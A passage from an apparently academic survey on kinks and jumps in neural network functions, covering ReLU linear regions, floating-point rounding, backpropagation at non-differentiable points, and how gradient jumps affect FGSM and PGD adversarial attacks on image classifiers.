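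The theorem may not cover convolutional networks. A convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which many weights are zero and others repeat. Such weights form a set of measure zero among all possible weights, so they could all be exceptions. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) notes that convolutional and residual networks with ReLU and pooling layers are also continuous and piecewise affine. Their outputs therefore have kinks only on a set of inputs of measure zero. Repeated weights can still produce exact ties. On a uniform patch of an image, a filter gives the same value at neighbouring positions, so every entry in a pooling window can be equal.

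With one hidden layer, almost every choice of weights gives each unit a kink along its whole hyperplane, but with two hidden layers, a set of weights with positive volume gives a network with no kinks. If all the weights and biases entering the second layer are negative, that layer outputs zero for every input, so the network's output is constant. When the signs are random and each layer has $n$ units, this happens with probability $2^{-n(n+1)}$, which is 1 in 64 for $n=2$ and negligible for the widths used in practice.

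Grigsby and Lindsey also consider the inputs and weights together. For a network with one input $x$, two units in the first layer and one in the second, they list every expression that can enter a ReLU:

$$ax+b,\quad cx+d,\quad e(ax+b)+f(cx+d)+g,\quad e(ax+b)+g,\quad f(cx+d)+g,\quad g.$$

Every kink, in the input or in the weights, lies where one of these polynomials is zero. The last polynomial is the second-layer bias $g$, which remains when both first-layer units are off. Setting $g=0$ produces the same kind of exception as $b=0$ in the example above. Together, these zero sets have measure zero in the joint space of inputs and weights.

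### The distance from an input to the nearest kink

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, calculate how much kink surface a given volume of input space contains on average. They assume a fully connected network with one output and random parameters. The weights must have a joint probability density, and the biases must have one conditional on all the other parameters. Let $u_j(x)$ be the weighted input to ReLU unit $j$ before subtracting its bias $b_j$, so that the unit switches where $u_j(x)=b_j$. The expected area of the kinks inside a bounded set $K$ is

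$$\sum_j \int_K \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla u_j(x)\|\;\rho_j(u_j(x))\;\mathbf{1}_j(x)\,\big]\,dx,$$

where $\rho_j$ is the density of the bias, and $\mathbf{1}_j(x)$ is 1 if some path of active units connects unit $j$ to the output and 0 otherwise.

The formula is easy to derive in one dimension. As $x$ moves by a small amount $dx$, $u_j$ moves across an interval of length $|u_j'|\,dx$. The unit switches if the bias lies in that interval, which happens with probability $\rho_j(u_j)\,|u_j'|\,dx$.

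For a network with $N$ ReLU units, the area of the kinks per unit volume is at most $2\,C_{\text{grad}}\,C_{\text{bias}}\,N$ if the weights and biases are independent, the average gradient norms are at most $C_{\text{grad}}$, and the bias densities are at most $C_{\text{bias}}$. A piecewise linear activation with two breakpoints, such as clipping, doubles this bound. The average distance from a uniformly random input in the unit cube to the nearest kink is therefore at least a constant divided by $N$.

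Depth affects these bounds only through $C_{\text{grad}}$. For a standard initialisation, where the weights have variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, $C_{\text{grad}}$ depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. If the layers are wide enough to keep this sum small, a deep network therefore has about as many kinks per unit volume as a shallow one with the same number of units.

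The formula still applies after training if the parameters have densities, but the constants are not guaranteed to stay moderate. Hanin and Rolnick therefore measured the distance in small fully connected networks during training on MNIST. Averaged over 10,000 points, the Euclidean distance to the nearest kink stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$. Results were similar for random points and for training or test images. In one network where they plotted the full distribution, individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) describes the theoretical result as both an upper and a lower bound, but the proof covers only the lower bound, so the evidence for the upper bound comes from these measurements.

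A rough calculation gives a similar constant. The distance from $x$ to the hyperplane of a random first-layer unit with no bias is about $r\,|g|$, where $r$ is the root-mean-square pixel value and $g$ is a standard normal number. The smallest of $N$ such distances averages about $1.25\,r/N$. For MNIST, $r$ is about 0.33, so the average is about $0.42/N$.

The table below applies the measured range to a network with 100,000 units and a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. It compares the distance to the nearest kink with one attack step that changes every pixel value by 2/255. The last column gives the largest change to any pixel value. For the nearest kink, this estimate assumes that the entries of a unit's gradient are roughly normally distributed.

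| | Euclidean length | Change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest kink | 0.000004 to 0.000015 | 0.00000009 to 0.00000034 |
| One attack step of 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.0078 |

The step is about 29,000 to 109,000 times as long as the distance to the nearest kink. This estimate is extrapolated from networks with far fewer units and no convolutions, but even if it were 100 times too high, the step would still be hundreds of times as long as that distance.

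The ratio doesn't give the number of kinks that the step crosses, because the nearest kink is close only in the direction perpendicular to it, and in 3,072 dimensions most other directions run almost parallel to its surface. For random units without biases, the fraction that switches between two inputs is the angle between the inputs divided by $\pi$. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5 and the step is roughly perpendicular to the image, the angle is about $0.0078/0.5=0.016$ radians, so about 0.5% of the units switch, or 500 out of 100,000. Changing a single pixel value by one brightness level (1/255) would still switch four or five. These figures are probably low for a trained classifier, because the same estimate gives 2% for a step of 8/255, whereas 7.73% of ReLU units switched in the FGSM experiment on CIFAR-10.

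A larger network has more kinks, but the gradient tends to jump less at each one. Under the rough assumptions used earlier for 1,000 units, switching a fraction $p$ of the units changes the gradient by about $\sqrt{2p}$ of its length, regardless of the number of units. For $p=0.5\%$, the change is 10%. Adding units therefore doesn't by itself make the gradient less reliable, which fits with wide random networks being nearly linear over short distances.

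*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) also argues against using the density of linear regions to measure how nonlinear a trained network is, because the density grows steadily with model size. It proposes a measure that also accounts for the size of each region and the affine function on it. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) keeps the density but averages it over small changes to the weights and over the data distribution, so the result describes the inputs that matter in use and does not depend on the exact position of each kink.

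### Maximum and typical numbers of regions

The number of linear regions could in principle be far larger than these densities suggest. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give an upper limit of $2^N$ for a network with $N$ ReLU units, one for each possible activation pattern. They also show how to choose weights so that the number grows exponentially with depth. For $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$, each at least $d$, the maximum is at least

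$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L-1}\left\lfloor \frac{n_i}{d}\right\rfloor^{d}\right)\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n_L}{j}.$$

The construction folds the input space. With one input, a layer of $p$ units can compute the zigzag

$$\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-1)+2\max(0,x-2)-\cdots,$$

which maps each of the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on up to $p$, onto the same interval from 0 to 1. Whatever the next layer computes on that interval therefore appears $p$ times in the input space. If the next layer is another zigzag, the number of copies becomes $p^2$.

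Trained networks come nowhere near this. In their companion paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units, 96 in total, and counted the activation regions. The next table compares typical counts with what the formula of Montúfar and colleagues shows the same architecture can reach. (Restricting a network to a line gives a network with one input, so the formula applies there as well.)

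| Where the regions lie | Typical number | Possible number |
|---|---|---|
| On a line through the origin and an MNIST image | about 96 | at least 33,792 |
| In the plane, for a network with two inputs | about 4,600 | at least 34.7 million |

The typical numbers match the predictions of $N$ for a line and $N^2/2$ for a plane. Even when Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to memorise random labels, which requires a function that varies rapidly, the counts rose by no more than a small constant factor.

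For a unit to add many regions, its weighted input has to cross the value of its bias many times. This requires either large swings in the input or a bias placed precisely within small ones, and neither is likely at random or easy for gradient descent to find. In one example, Hanin and Rolnick added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network with an exponential number of teeth, and most of the pieces disappeared.

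Montúfar and colleagues point out that a sufficiently small change to the weights preserves every region, because each one has positive volume. Therefore, the weights that achieve a given number of regions, even a very large number, have a positive but possibly tiny probability.

The typical number of regions is far below the upper limit but still enormous. For a network with $N$ units and $d$ inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's heuristic gives at most about $N^d/d!$ regions on average across the whole input space when $N$ is much larger than $d$. With 100,000 units and 3,072 pixel values, this is around $10^{5979}$, compared with the limit of $2^{100{,}000}$, or about $10^{30{,}103}$. Croce and Hein show that finding the smallest adversarial perturbation within one region is an efficiently solvable convex problem, but there are far too many regions to search them all.

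Max operations can add more kinks per unit than ReLU. According to a formula in *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021), a single layer of $n$ maxout units with $K$ linear functions each has at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}(K-1)^j$$

regions. On a line this is $1+n(K-1)$. Each unit can therefore add up to $K-1$ kinks, while a first-layer ReLU adds at most one. A two-by-two pooling window over a layer of linear filters works in the same way with $K=4$, so a line can cross up to three changes of winner in each window.

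### Which architectures have jumps

Kinks are standard in older image classifiers but not in their successors. The table below describes how several well-known designs behave in exact arithmetic. The gradient normally changes at a value jump too, so the label "value jumps" means that the output is discontinuous at certain inputs and has no kinks elsewhere.

| Architecture | Activation | Pooling or selection | Jumps |
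|---|---|---|---|
| VGG (2014) | ReLU | five max-pooling layers | kinks |
| ResNet (2015) | ReLU | one max-pooling layer, then average pooling | kinks |
| MobileNetV3 (2019) | ReLU and hard-swish | average pooling | kinks |
| Vision transformer (2020) | GELU | softmax attention | neither |
| ConvNeXt (2022) | GELU | average pooling | neither |
| Llama 3 (2024) | SwiGLU | softmax attention | neither |
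| Qwen3, dense models (2025) | SwiGLU | softmax attention | neither |
| Qwen3, mixture-of-experts models (2025) | SwiGLU | 8 of 128 experts | value jumps |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | SwiGLU | 8 of 256 experts, plus one that always runs | value jumps |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | SwiGLU with clipping | 4 of 128 experts | value jumps and kinks |

The original transformer of 2017 used ReLU in its feed-forward blocks and so had kinks. Most later language models replaced it with a gated block. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, write the two designs as

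$$W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In SwiGLU, $\sigma$ is SiLU, so every step of the gated block is differentiable. OpenAI's gpt-oss models also clip the values that enter the gate and the other branch, which puts kinks back at the clipping limits.

Choosing only some of the experts causes value jumps whether or not the router has learned anything, because even an untrained router divides its input space into cells with hard borders. Smithline and Mascioli trained one-layer transformers on small arithmetic tasks and compared a learned router with one whose random weights they froze at the start. Both solved an addition task with 100% accuracy.

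Selection can also happen inside attention. In DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), a small scoring network selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each token to attend to. When two tokens tie for the last place, the output can jump. The scoring network contains ReLU units, but its scores only determine which tokens are selected, so the ReLU kinks do not cause kinks in the output.

In language models, these jumps occur in the space of token embeddings, the vectors that represent words or parts of words. The text itself is discrete, so it has no gradient. An attacker who alters an image given to a multimodal model works with continuous pixel values, as with an image classifier.

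### Rounding turns every network into a step function

On a computer, even a network from the "neither" group has value jumps, because its inputs, intermediate results and outputs all come from finite sets of numbers. If we extend the computed function to all real inputs by rounding them first, it is constant between the points where the rounding changes, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation still gives a useful gradient because it uses the derivative formulas of the exact operations and ignores the rounding.

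The size of the steps depends on the number format. The spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two, as this table shows for two ranges.

| Format | Spacing between 0.5 and 1 | Spacing between 8 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (float32) | 0.00000006 | 0.00000095 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 0.00049 | 0.0078 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.0039 | 0.0625 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 0.0625 | 1 |

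In float32 these steps are too small to matter for most attacks. But in the 100,000-unit example, the nearest kink is about 0.00000009 to 0.00000034 away per pixel value. For a bright pixel, this is between one and six times the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers, so it makes little sense there to speak of approaching a kink arbitrarily closely.

In bfloat16, the gaps between representable numbers are about as large as the perturbations. A change of 2/255 to a pixel value between 0.5 and 1 moves it by two representable numbers. A smaller attack step of 0.001 from 0.75 has no effect, because the result rounds back to 0.75. A class score near 10 can only change in multiples of 0.0625, so the measured response to a small perturbation will often be zero.

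Quantisation stores numbers in very few bits to save memory and computation. Rounding the weights changes the network, but in exact arithmetic its output is just as continuous in the input as before. Rounding the activations inserts a step function after each layer. For example, if 8-bit integers cover the range from 0 to 6, an activation jumps by about 0.024 whenever it crosses a rounding point.

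### Smooth attention can still have a very steep gradient

An architecture without jumps may not satisfy the smoothness condition that convergence proofs use. Take a self-attention layer with three tokens, each of which is a single number: $t$, $s$ and $-s$. Let the attention score of two tokens be their product. The output for the first token is

$$f(t)=\frac{t\,e^{t^2}+s\,e^{st}-s\,e^{-st}}{e^{t^2}+e^{st}+e^{-st}}.$$

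This function has derivatives of every order. At $t=0$ its slope is $(1+2s^2)/3$, which is 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$. The slope changes by up to about $0.35\,s^3$ per unit of $t$, or 350 for $s=10$ and 350,000 for $s=100$. If $s$ can be arbitrarily large, neither the slope nor its rate of change has a finite bound. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs.

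The gradient of a ReLU network jumps but stays bounded, because the network has only finitely many linear regions. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) estimates how large the gradient can get when the weights are random and the biases are zero. If the layers are wide enough, its greatest Euclidean length anywhere in the input space is, with high probability, within a constant factor of $\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}$ for input dimension $d$ and $L$ hidden layers, so it grows very slowly with depth.

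Most transformers normalise their tokens before attention, which limits $s$ and makes the constants finite. The constants can still be large, because the query and key weights multiply the scores. If these weights multiply every score by a large factor $a$, the slope at $t=0$ grows in proportion to $a$, and the slope's greatest rate of change grows in proportion to $a^2$. With $s=1$ and $a=1{,}000$, the output rises from −0.95 to 0.95 as $t$ goes from −0.003 to 0.003. An attack step of 2/255, or 0.0078, can cross this whole interval, so for an attacker this smooth function behaves much like one with a value jump.

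## What backpropagation returns at a kink

In theory, an input lands exactly on a kink with probability zero, but this does happen on a computer because pixel values and intermediate results come from finite sets of numbers. Backpropagation still returns a single vector at the kink, although the gradient does not exist there.

### The Clarke subdifferential and the software's choice

At a kink, mathematicians replace the gradient with a set, the Clarke subdifferential. It contains every limit of gradients at nearby differentiable points, together with all weighted averages of those limits:

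$$\partial^c f(x)=\mathrm{conv}\Big\{\lim_{k\to\infty}\nabla f(x_k)\;:\;x_k\to x,\ f\text{ differentiable at each }x_k\Big\},$$

where conv is the convex hull. The slope of ReLU is 0 on one side of zero and 1 on the other, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero is the interval $[0,1]$. At a point where the function has a continuous gradient, the set contains only that gradient.

Software has to pick one value for the slope at a kink. Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021) note in *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation* that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use 0 as the slope of ReLU at zero. The program then applies the chain rule as if this were an ordinary derivative. In the earlier two-unit network, the gradient changes from $(3,-1)$ to $(5,3)$ at the point $(0.60, 0.20)$. If the program uses a slope of $s$ there, backpropagation returns $(3+2s,\,-1+4s)$. With $s=0$ this is $(3,-1)$,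 the gradient on the side where the unit is off.

When entries tie in max-pooling, the Clarke subdifferential contains every way of dividing a total weight of 1 among them. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, describes the usual choice, which gives all the weight to the first tied entry, or $(1,0,0,0)$ for four equal entries. An alternative he calls "minimal", because it has the smallest norm, gives each of the four entries 0.25.

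### Where the chain rule fails

The result can depend on how the programmer writes a function. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)+s$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ for every $s$. At $s=0$, backpropagation gives the first term a derivative of 0 and the second a derivative of 1, so it returns 1. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ itself it returns 0. Both values lie in the Clarke subdifferential, but Bertoin and colleagues extend the trick to

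$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+c\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+x\big).$$

The bracket is always zero, so the function is still ReLU, but backpropagation returns $c$ as its derivative at zero, and $c$ can be any number.

In another example, from Boustany, the answer is wrong without any redundant terms:

$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\tfrac13\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

This function has slope $\tfrac13$ for negative $x$ and 2 for positive $x$, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero is $[\tfrac13,2]$. Backpropagation returns 0, which is outside this interval. If $a$ and $b$ are the slopes of the two ReLU units, the chain rule gives $2a+b/3$. Exactly one unit is on when $x$ is nonzero, so $(a,b)$ is either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. At zero, backpropagation uses $(0,0)$, which does not occur at any other $x$.

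An attacker can raise $f$ by increasing $x$, because $f$ is increasing everywhere. But backpropagation returns a gradient of 0 at the kink, and the sign of 0 is 0, so FGSM leaves $x$ unchanged.

### What conservative fields guarantee

The values that backpropagation returns still fit a consistent theory. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, consider a rule $D$ that assigns a set of vectors to each point. They call $D$ a conservative field for $f$ if integrating it along a path always recovers the change in $f$:

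$$f(\gamma(1))-f(\gamma(0))=\int_0^1 v(t)\cdot\dot\gamma(t)\,dt$$

for every absolutely continuous path $\gamma$ and every measurable choice of $v(t)$ from $D(\gamma(t))$. (The definition also requires each set to be non-empty and compact, and $D$ to have a closed graph, so that it includes the limits of its own values.)

For the function above, $D$ can be $\{\tfrac13\}$ for negative $x$, $\{2\}$ for positive $x$ and $\{0,\tfrac13,2\}$ at zero. The extra 0 does not change the integral, because a path spends no time at zero if it crosses it and has zero velocity if it rests there.

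With more than one input, a path can run along a kink, so the condition is stricter. In the two-unit network, the output rises at a rate of 7 in the direction $(2,-1)$ along the boundary. Every vector in $D$ must give this rate at almost every point on the boundary. The vectors can therefore differ only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, as the gradients on the two sides do.

Bolte and Pauwels prove that automatic differentiation, the general method that includes backpropagation, yields a conservative field for a broad class of functions. They also prove that every conservative field equals the ordinary gradient except on a set of measure zero. The Clarke subdifferential is the smallest conservative field whose sets are convex, so the convex hull of $D(x)$ contains it. At a local maximum or minimum, this hull contains zero. It can also contain zero at other points, such as $x=0$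 for $f$, so a returned gradient of zero does not prove that an attack has reached a maximum.

These results hold for derivatives with respect to the input as well as the weights. But "almost everywhere" is a weak guarantee on a computer, because the finite set of numbers a computer can represent has measure zero. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, construct a program that places a cancelling pair of ReLU units at every representable number. The program computes $x$ plus a constant, but the derivative backpropagation returns can be wrong at every input the computer can store.

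### Derivatives in the weights and in the input

Lee and colleagues prove much stronger results for derivatives with respect to the weights of realistic networks. If every unit has its own bias, backpropagation returns the correct derivative wherever one exists. At a kink, it returns an element of the Clarke subdifferential if the software uses 0 or 1 as the slope of ReLU at zero. The bias matters because changing it slightly moves the unit off its threshold without changing its inputs from earlier layers.

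An attacker has no such control, since changing a pixel moves many units at once. Adding biases to the earlier example shows the difference:

$$f(x,b_1,b_2)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\tfrac13\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+b_2).$$

At $x=b_1=b_2=0$, backpropagation returns the derivative $(0,0)$ for the two biases. This is a Clarke element, because making both biases slightly negative turns both units off. The same backward pass also returns 0 for $x$, but this is not a Clarke element when the biases are fixed at zero, because no nearby $x$ turns both units off.

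*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives a different condition for gradients with respect to the input, called general position. A ReLU network with $d$-dimensional inputs is in general position if, for any $k$ units, the inputs that put all $k$ at their thresholds form a finite union of polytopes of dimension $d-k$. This means that no more than $d$ units can be at their thresholds at once. In such a network, if each ReLU's slope at zero can take any value in $[0,1]$, the set of gradients the chain rule produces is exactly the Clarke subdifferential with respect to the input.

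They also prove that the networks not in general position have measure zero in parameter space. The example with zero biases is one of these exceptions, because it has one input and two units that switch at the same place. If $b_1=0.1$ and $b_2=0$, the units switch at different places and the problem disappears. As with the theorem of Grigsby and Lindsey, convolutional networks could be among the exceptions because they share weights.

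General position also limits the length of the returned vector. Jordan and Dimakis show that a network's Lipschitz constant, the greatest ratio of output change to input change, equals the largest norm in its Clarke subdifferentials. Each vector in a Clarke subdifferential is a weighted average of nearby gradients, so it cannot be longer than the longest of them. *LipBaB* (2021), another method for computing this constant, can therefore ignore the non-differentiable points. If a network is in general position, an attacker who lands exactly on a kink cannot get a gradient much longer than those at neighbouring inputs.

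### How often exact hits occur

Bertoin and colleagues discovered the effect of exact hits by training two networks on MNIST, one with the slope of ReLU at zero set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. The networks were otherwise identical, with hidden layers of 2,000 and 128 units and the same starting weights. Both were trained in 32-bit arithmetic on the same images in the same order. Their weights stayed equal until step 65, when a first-layer pre-activation was exactly zero for some image in the batch, and then diverged. A repeat run with slope 0 matched the original exactly, which ruled out other causes.

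They then drew random weights and checked whether the two slopes gave different gradients for any image in the dataset. Boustany did the same for max-pooling in the convolutional network VGG11 on CIFAR-10, comparing the first-entry rule with the averaging rule. He counted a difference only if it exceeded a threshold based on ordinary numerical variation. The next table shows how strongly the results depend on precision.

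| Precision | ReLU, MNIST: weight draws affected | Max-pooling, CIFAR-10: weight draws affected | Max-pooling, CIFAR-10: batches affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | all | 100% | 100% |
| 32 bits | about 10% to 90% | 100% | 46.67% |
| 64 bits | none seen | 0% | 0% |

A draw of weights counts as affected if even one pre-activation in the dataset is exactly zero, so these percentages can be high even when exact zeros are rare. In the MNIST network, 60,000 training images and 2,128 hidden units produce about 128 million pre-activations. If these are spread evenly over a range of width 1, in multiples of the gap between representable numbers near 0.01, the expected number of exact zeros is about 970 in 16-bit arithmetic (float16), 0.12 in 32-bit and 0.0000000002 in 64-bit. These estimates reproduce the pattern in the table.

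Lee and colleagues prove a related bound for exact arithmetic. For one input, a ReLU network with biases is non-differentiable at a fraction of its representable weight settings that is at most the number of units divided by the number of values each weight can take. For 100,000 units and $2^{32}$ values, this is about 0.002%. For the same number of units with 16-bit weights, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

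The architecture affects the share of affected batches less than the precision does. Boustany found similar shares in VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, although batch normalisation increased the share considerably at 32 bits. The differences in the gradient, summed over all the weights, were usually tiny. In a small convolutional network on MNIST at 32 bits, about 98.8% of them were between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, which is rounding error. The distribution of the other 1.2% peaked around $10^{-3}$.

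Evidence that the choice of slope at zero affects training has weakened since 2021. Bertoin and colleagues first reported, based on two runs, that slope 0 gave over 10 percentage points more accuracy on ImageNet than slope 1. According to Boustany, they published an erratum in 2023 that describes the effect on learning as considerably smaller. A replication by Martorella and Ramírez (2023), in *[Re]: Numerical Influence of ReLU'(0) on Backpropagation* found that the loss of a fully connected network fluctuated around about the same average for different slopes at 32 bits, with a small offset at 16 bits. On MobileNetV3, the default slope gave more stable and slightly better results overall.

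Boustany also tested more extreme rules for pooling ties, which return $(1-\beta)$ times the first-entry vector plus $\beta$ times the average. Values of $\beta$ above 1 fall outside the Clarke subdifferential. In VGG11 at 32-bit precision, values of $\beta$ up to 1,000 had little effect on accuracy, but 10,000 made training unstable.

### Ties that an attacker meets

These measurements concern gradients with respect to the weights. An attack uses the same forward pass, so its pre-activations hit zero for the same reasons, but some images make ties much more likely than random rounding alone would.

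The black background pixels of an MNIST image are exactly 0. If the first layer has no biases, every unit whose inputs are all background pixels is exactly at its threshold. If backpropagation uses a slope of 0 there, no gradient passes through these units, so a pixel that feeds only such units gets a gradient of zero. FGSM then leaves the pixel unchanged even if brightening it would raise the loss. The function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\tfrac13\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is a small network of this kind, with $x$ as a black pixel. Its output rises at a rate of 2 as the pixel brightens, but backpropagation returns a slope of 0. Starting the attack from a random point, as Mądry and colleagues do, moves most of these units off their thresholds.

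Suppose a max-pooling window covers four pixels, each with brightness 100, and an attacker wants to lower the maximum by changing each pixel by at most 8. Under the first-entry rule, FGSM lowers one pixel to 92 and the maximum stays at 100. Under the averaging rule, it lowers all four and the maximum falls to 92. Seven PGD steps of size 2 from the same starting point lower the maximum to 98 under the first rule and to 92 under the second.

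This failure would occur even without an exact tie. If the pixels were 100.1, 100.2, 100.3 and 100.4, the gradient would exist but would still point to only one pixel. FGSM would lower the maximum by only 0.1, because its step crosses a kink almost immediately. A random start removes the tie but not this problem. The averaging rule happens to give a better direction than the gradient at any nearby point.

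Ties can also persist during an attack. If PGD starts from the original image and moves each pixel by a whole number of brightness levels, every iterate stays on the same grid of 256 levels. Pixels that start equal and receive the same updates stay equal.

Low precision adds ties even without uniform patches. Bfloat16 has only 128 distinct values between 0.5 and 1. If the four entries of a pooling window take these values independently and with equal probability, about one window in 64 has a tie for the largest entry, compared with about one in 4 million in float32. The bfloat16 rate of 1.6% is still far below the 20.60% of pooling winners that changed during a single FGSM step of 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

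Exact hits on ReLU kinks are even rarer in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If half of all weight draws produce one hit among the 128 million pre-activations on MNIST, a network with 100,000 units would have one hit in about every 1,800 gradient computations. Roughly 1% of 20-step attacks would then include a hit, usually at a single unit. In a network in general position, the software would treat that unit as off, and the attacker would get the same gradient as at an input a negligible distance away. By the earlier estimate, each step of 2/255 switches about 500 units in a network of this size, so crossings outnumber exact hits by about a million to one.

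## How jumps in the gradient mislead attacks on a classifier's input

A gradient describes a piecewise linear loss only up to the first kink, so an attack step that crosses many kinks can gain much less than the gradient predicts. This affects FGSM most, because it moves the input the full permitted distance in one step. Attacks with many steps lose little on most networks if they shorten their steps and keep the best input they find.

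### The error of the linear prediction

Suppose the loss $F$ is piecewise linear and an attacker moves in a straight line from $x$ to $x+d$. At the start, the loss changes at a rate of $\nabla F(x)\cdot d$ per full step. If the move crosses a kink after a fraction $t_i$ of the step, and the gradient jumps there by $\Delta_i$, the rate changes by $\Delta_i\cdot d$. The change lasts for the rest of the step, which is a fraction $1-t_i$. Adding up all the kinks gives

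$$F(x+d)=F(x)+\nabla F(x)\cdot d+\sum_i(\Delta_i\cdot d)\,(1-t_i).$$

The first two terms on the right are the prediction that FGSM relies on, and the sum is the error in that prediction. Kinks near the start of the step contribute most. A kink whose surface runs almost parallel to the step contributes little, because $\Delta_i$ is perpendicular to that surface.

For a ReLU unit, each contribution has the same sign as $\partial F/\partial h_i$, the effect of the unit's output on the loss. When the unit switches on, $\Delta_i\cdot d$ is this derivative times the rate at which the pre-activation rises. When the unit switches off, the jump and the rate both change sign, so the product keeps the same sign. The kink therefore raises the loss above the prediction if increasing the unit's output increases the loss, and lowers it otherwise. The same holds for max-pooling, with the window's output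 in place of the unit's.

*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) suggests that kinks can also help an attacker, who might do better by exploiting them with iterative attacks from random starting points to switch as many units as possible.

Inside each linear region of a ReLU classifier, the class scores are affine in the input. Cross-entropy is a convex function of those scores, so its curvature there can only raise the loss above what the gradient predicts. If an FGSM step increases the loss by less than predicted, the shortfall must come from the kinks between regions, apart from rounding error.

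Many small kinks act much like curvature. If a step of length $s$ crosses $\rho$ kinks per unit length, and each raises the slope by $j$, the error in the linear prediction is about $\tfrac12\rho j s^2$. A smooth function with $L=\rho j$ has the same error bound. The nine-kink loss in the background section has $\rho=100$ and $j=1$, so a move of 0.05 to the right gives an error of 0.125, which is the gap between the predicted change of −0.05 and the actual gain of 0.075.

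In a real network, some kinks raise the slope and others lower it, so their contributions partly cancel. By the earlier estimate, a step of 2/255 crosses about 500 kinks in a network of 100,000 units. If every jump has the same size, the total error is about 250 times $\Delta_i\cdot d$ for a single kink when all the signs match, and typically about 13 times when the signs are random. The number of kinks on a path is therefore a poor guide to the error unless we also know how much their contributions cancel.

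### An example with two pixels

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the changes to two pixels, each limited to 0.1 in either direction, and let the loss be

$$F=x_1+0.5\,x_2-3\max(0,\;x_1-0.02).$$

The gradient is $(1, 0.5)$ when $x_1$ is below 0.02 and $(-2, 0.5)$ above it. The highest loss the attacker can reach is 0.07, at $(0.02, 0.10)$.

From the origin, FGSM moves to $(0.1, 0.1)$. The gradient at the origin predicts that the loss will rise by 0.15, but it falls to −0.09. The step crosses the kink a fifth of the way along, and $\Delta\cdot d=-0.3$, so the formula gives an error of $-0.3\times0.8=-0.24$, which is exactly the difference between the actual and predicted changes. About 79% of points chosen at random within the limits have a higher loss than the FGSM point.

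PGD with a step size of 0.02 does much better. The next table applies to software that uses a slope of 0 for ReLU at zero.

| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The attack reaches the maximum loss of 0.07 at step 5, then alternates between losses of 0.03 and 0.07 forever. If it returns its last point, the loss is 0.03 after 20 steps and 0.07 after 21. If it returns the best point it has found, the loss is 0.07 in both cases. The loss would alternate between 0.05 and 0.07 if the software used a slope of 1 at the kink, but the best point would be the same.

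PGD reaches the maximum here only because the kink is one step from the start. With a step size of 0.03, it ends up alternating between $(0, 0.10)$ and $(0.03, 0.10)$. Both have a loss of 0.05, so keeping the best point doesn't help. In this example, the loss at the better of the two points can be below the maximum by up to two thirds of the step size. Halving the step halves this bound.

Short steps fix the overshooting, but they can keep an attacker from finding a higher loss elsewhere. In the nine-kink example, an attacker who takes tiny steps from 0.005 always moves left and never reaches the higher loss on the right. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) explains that the gradient can point the wrong way for a step that leaves the current region, but a step that is too short may never escape the regions around a poor local maximum. The paper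 argues that increasing the step size is not a robust solution, and looks for directions that take neighbouring regions into account.

### Step-size control in AutoAttack

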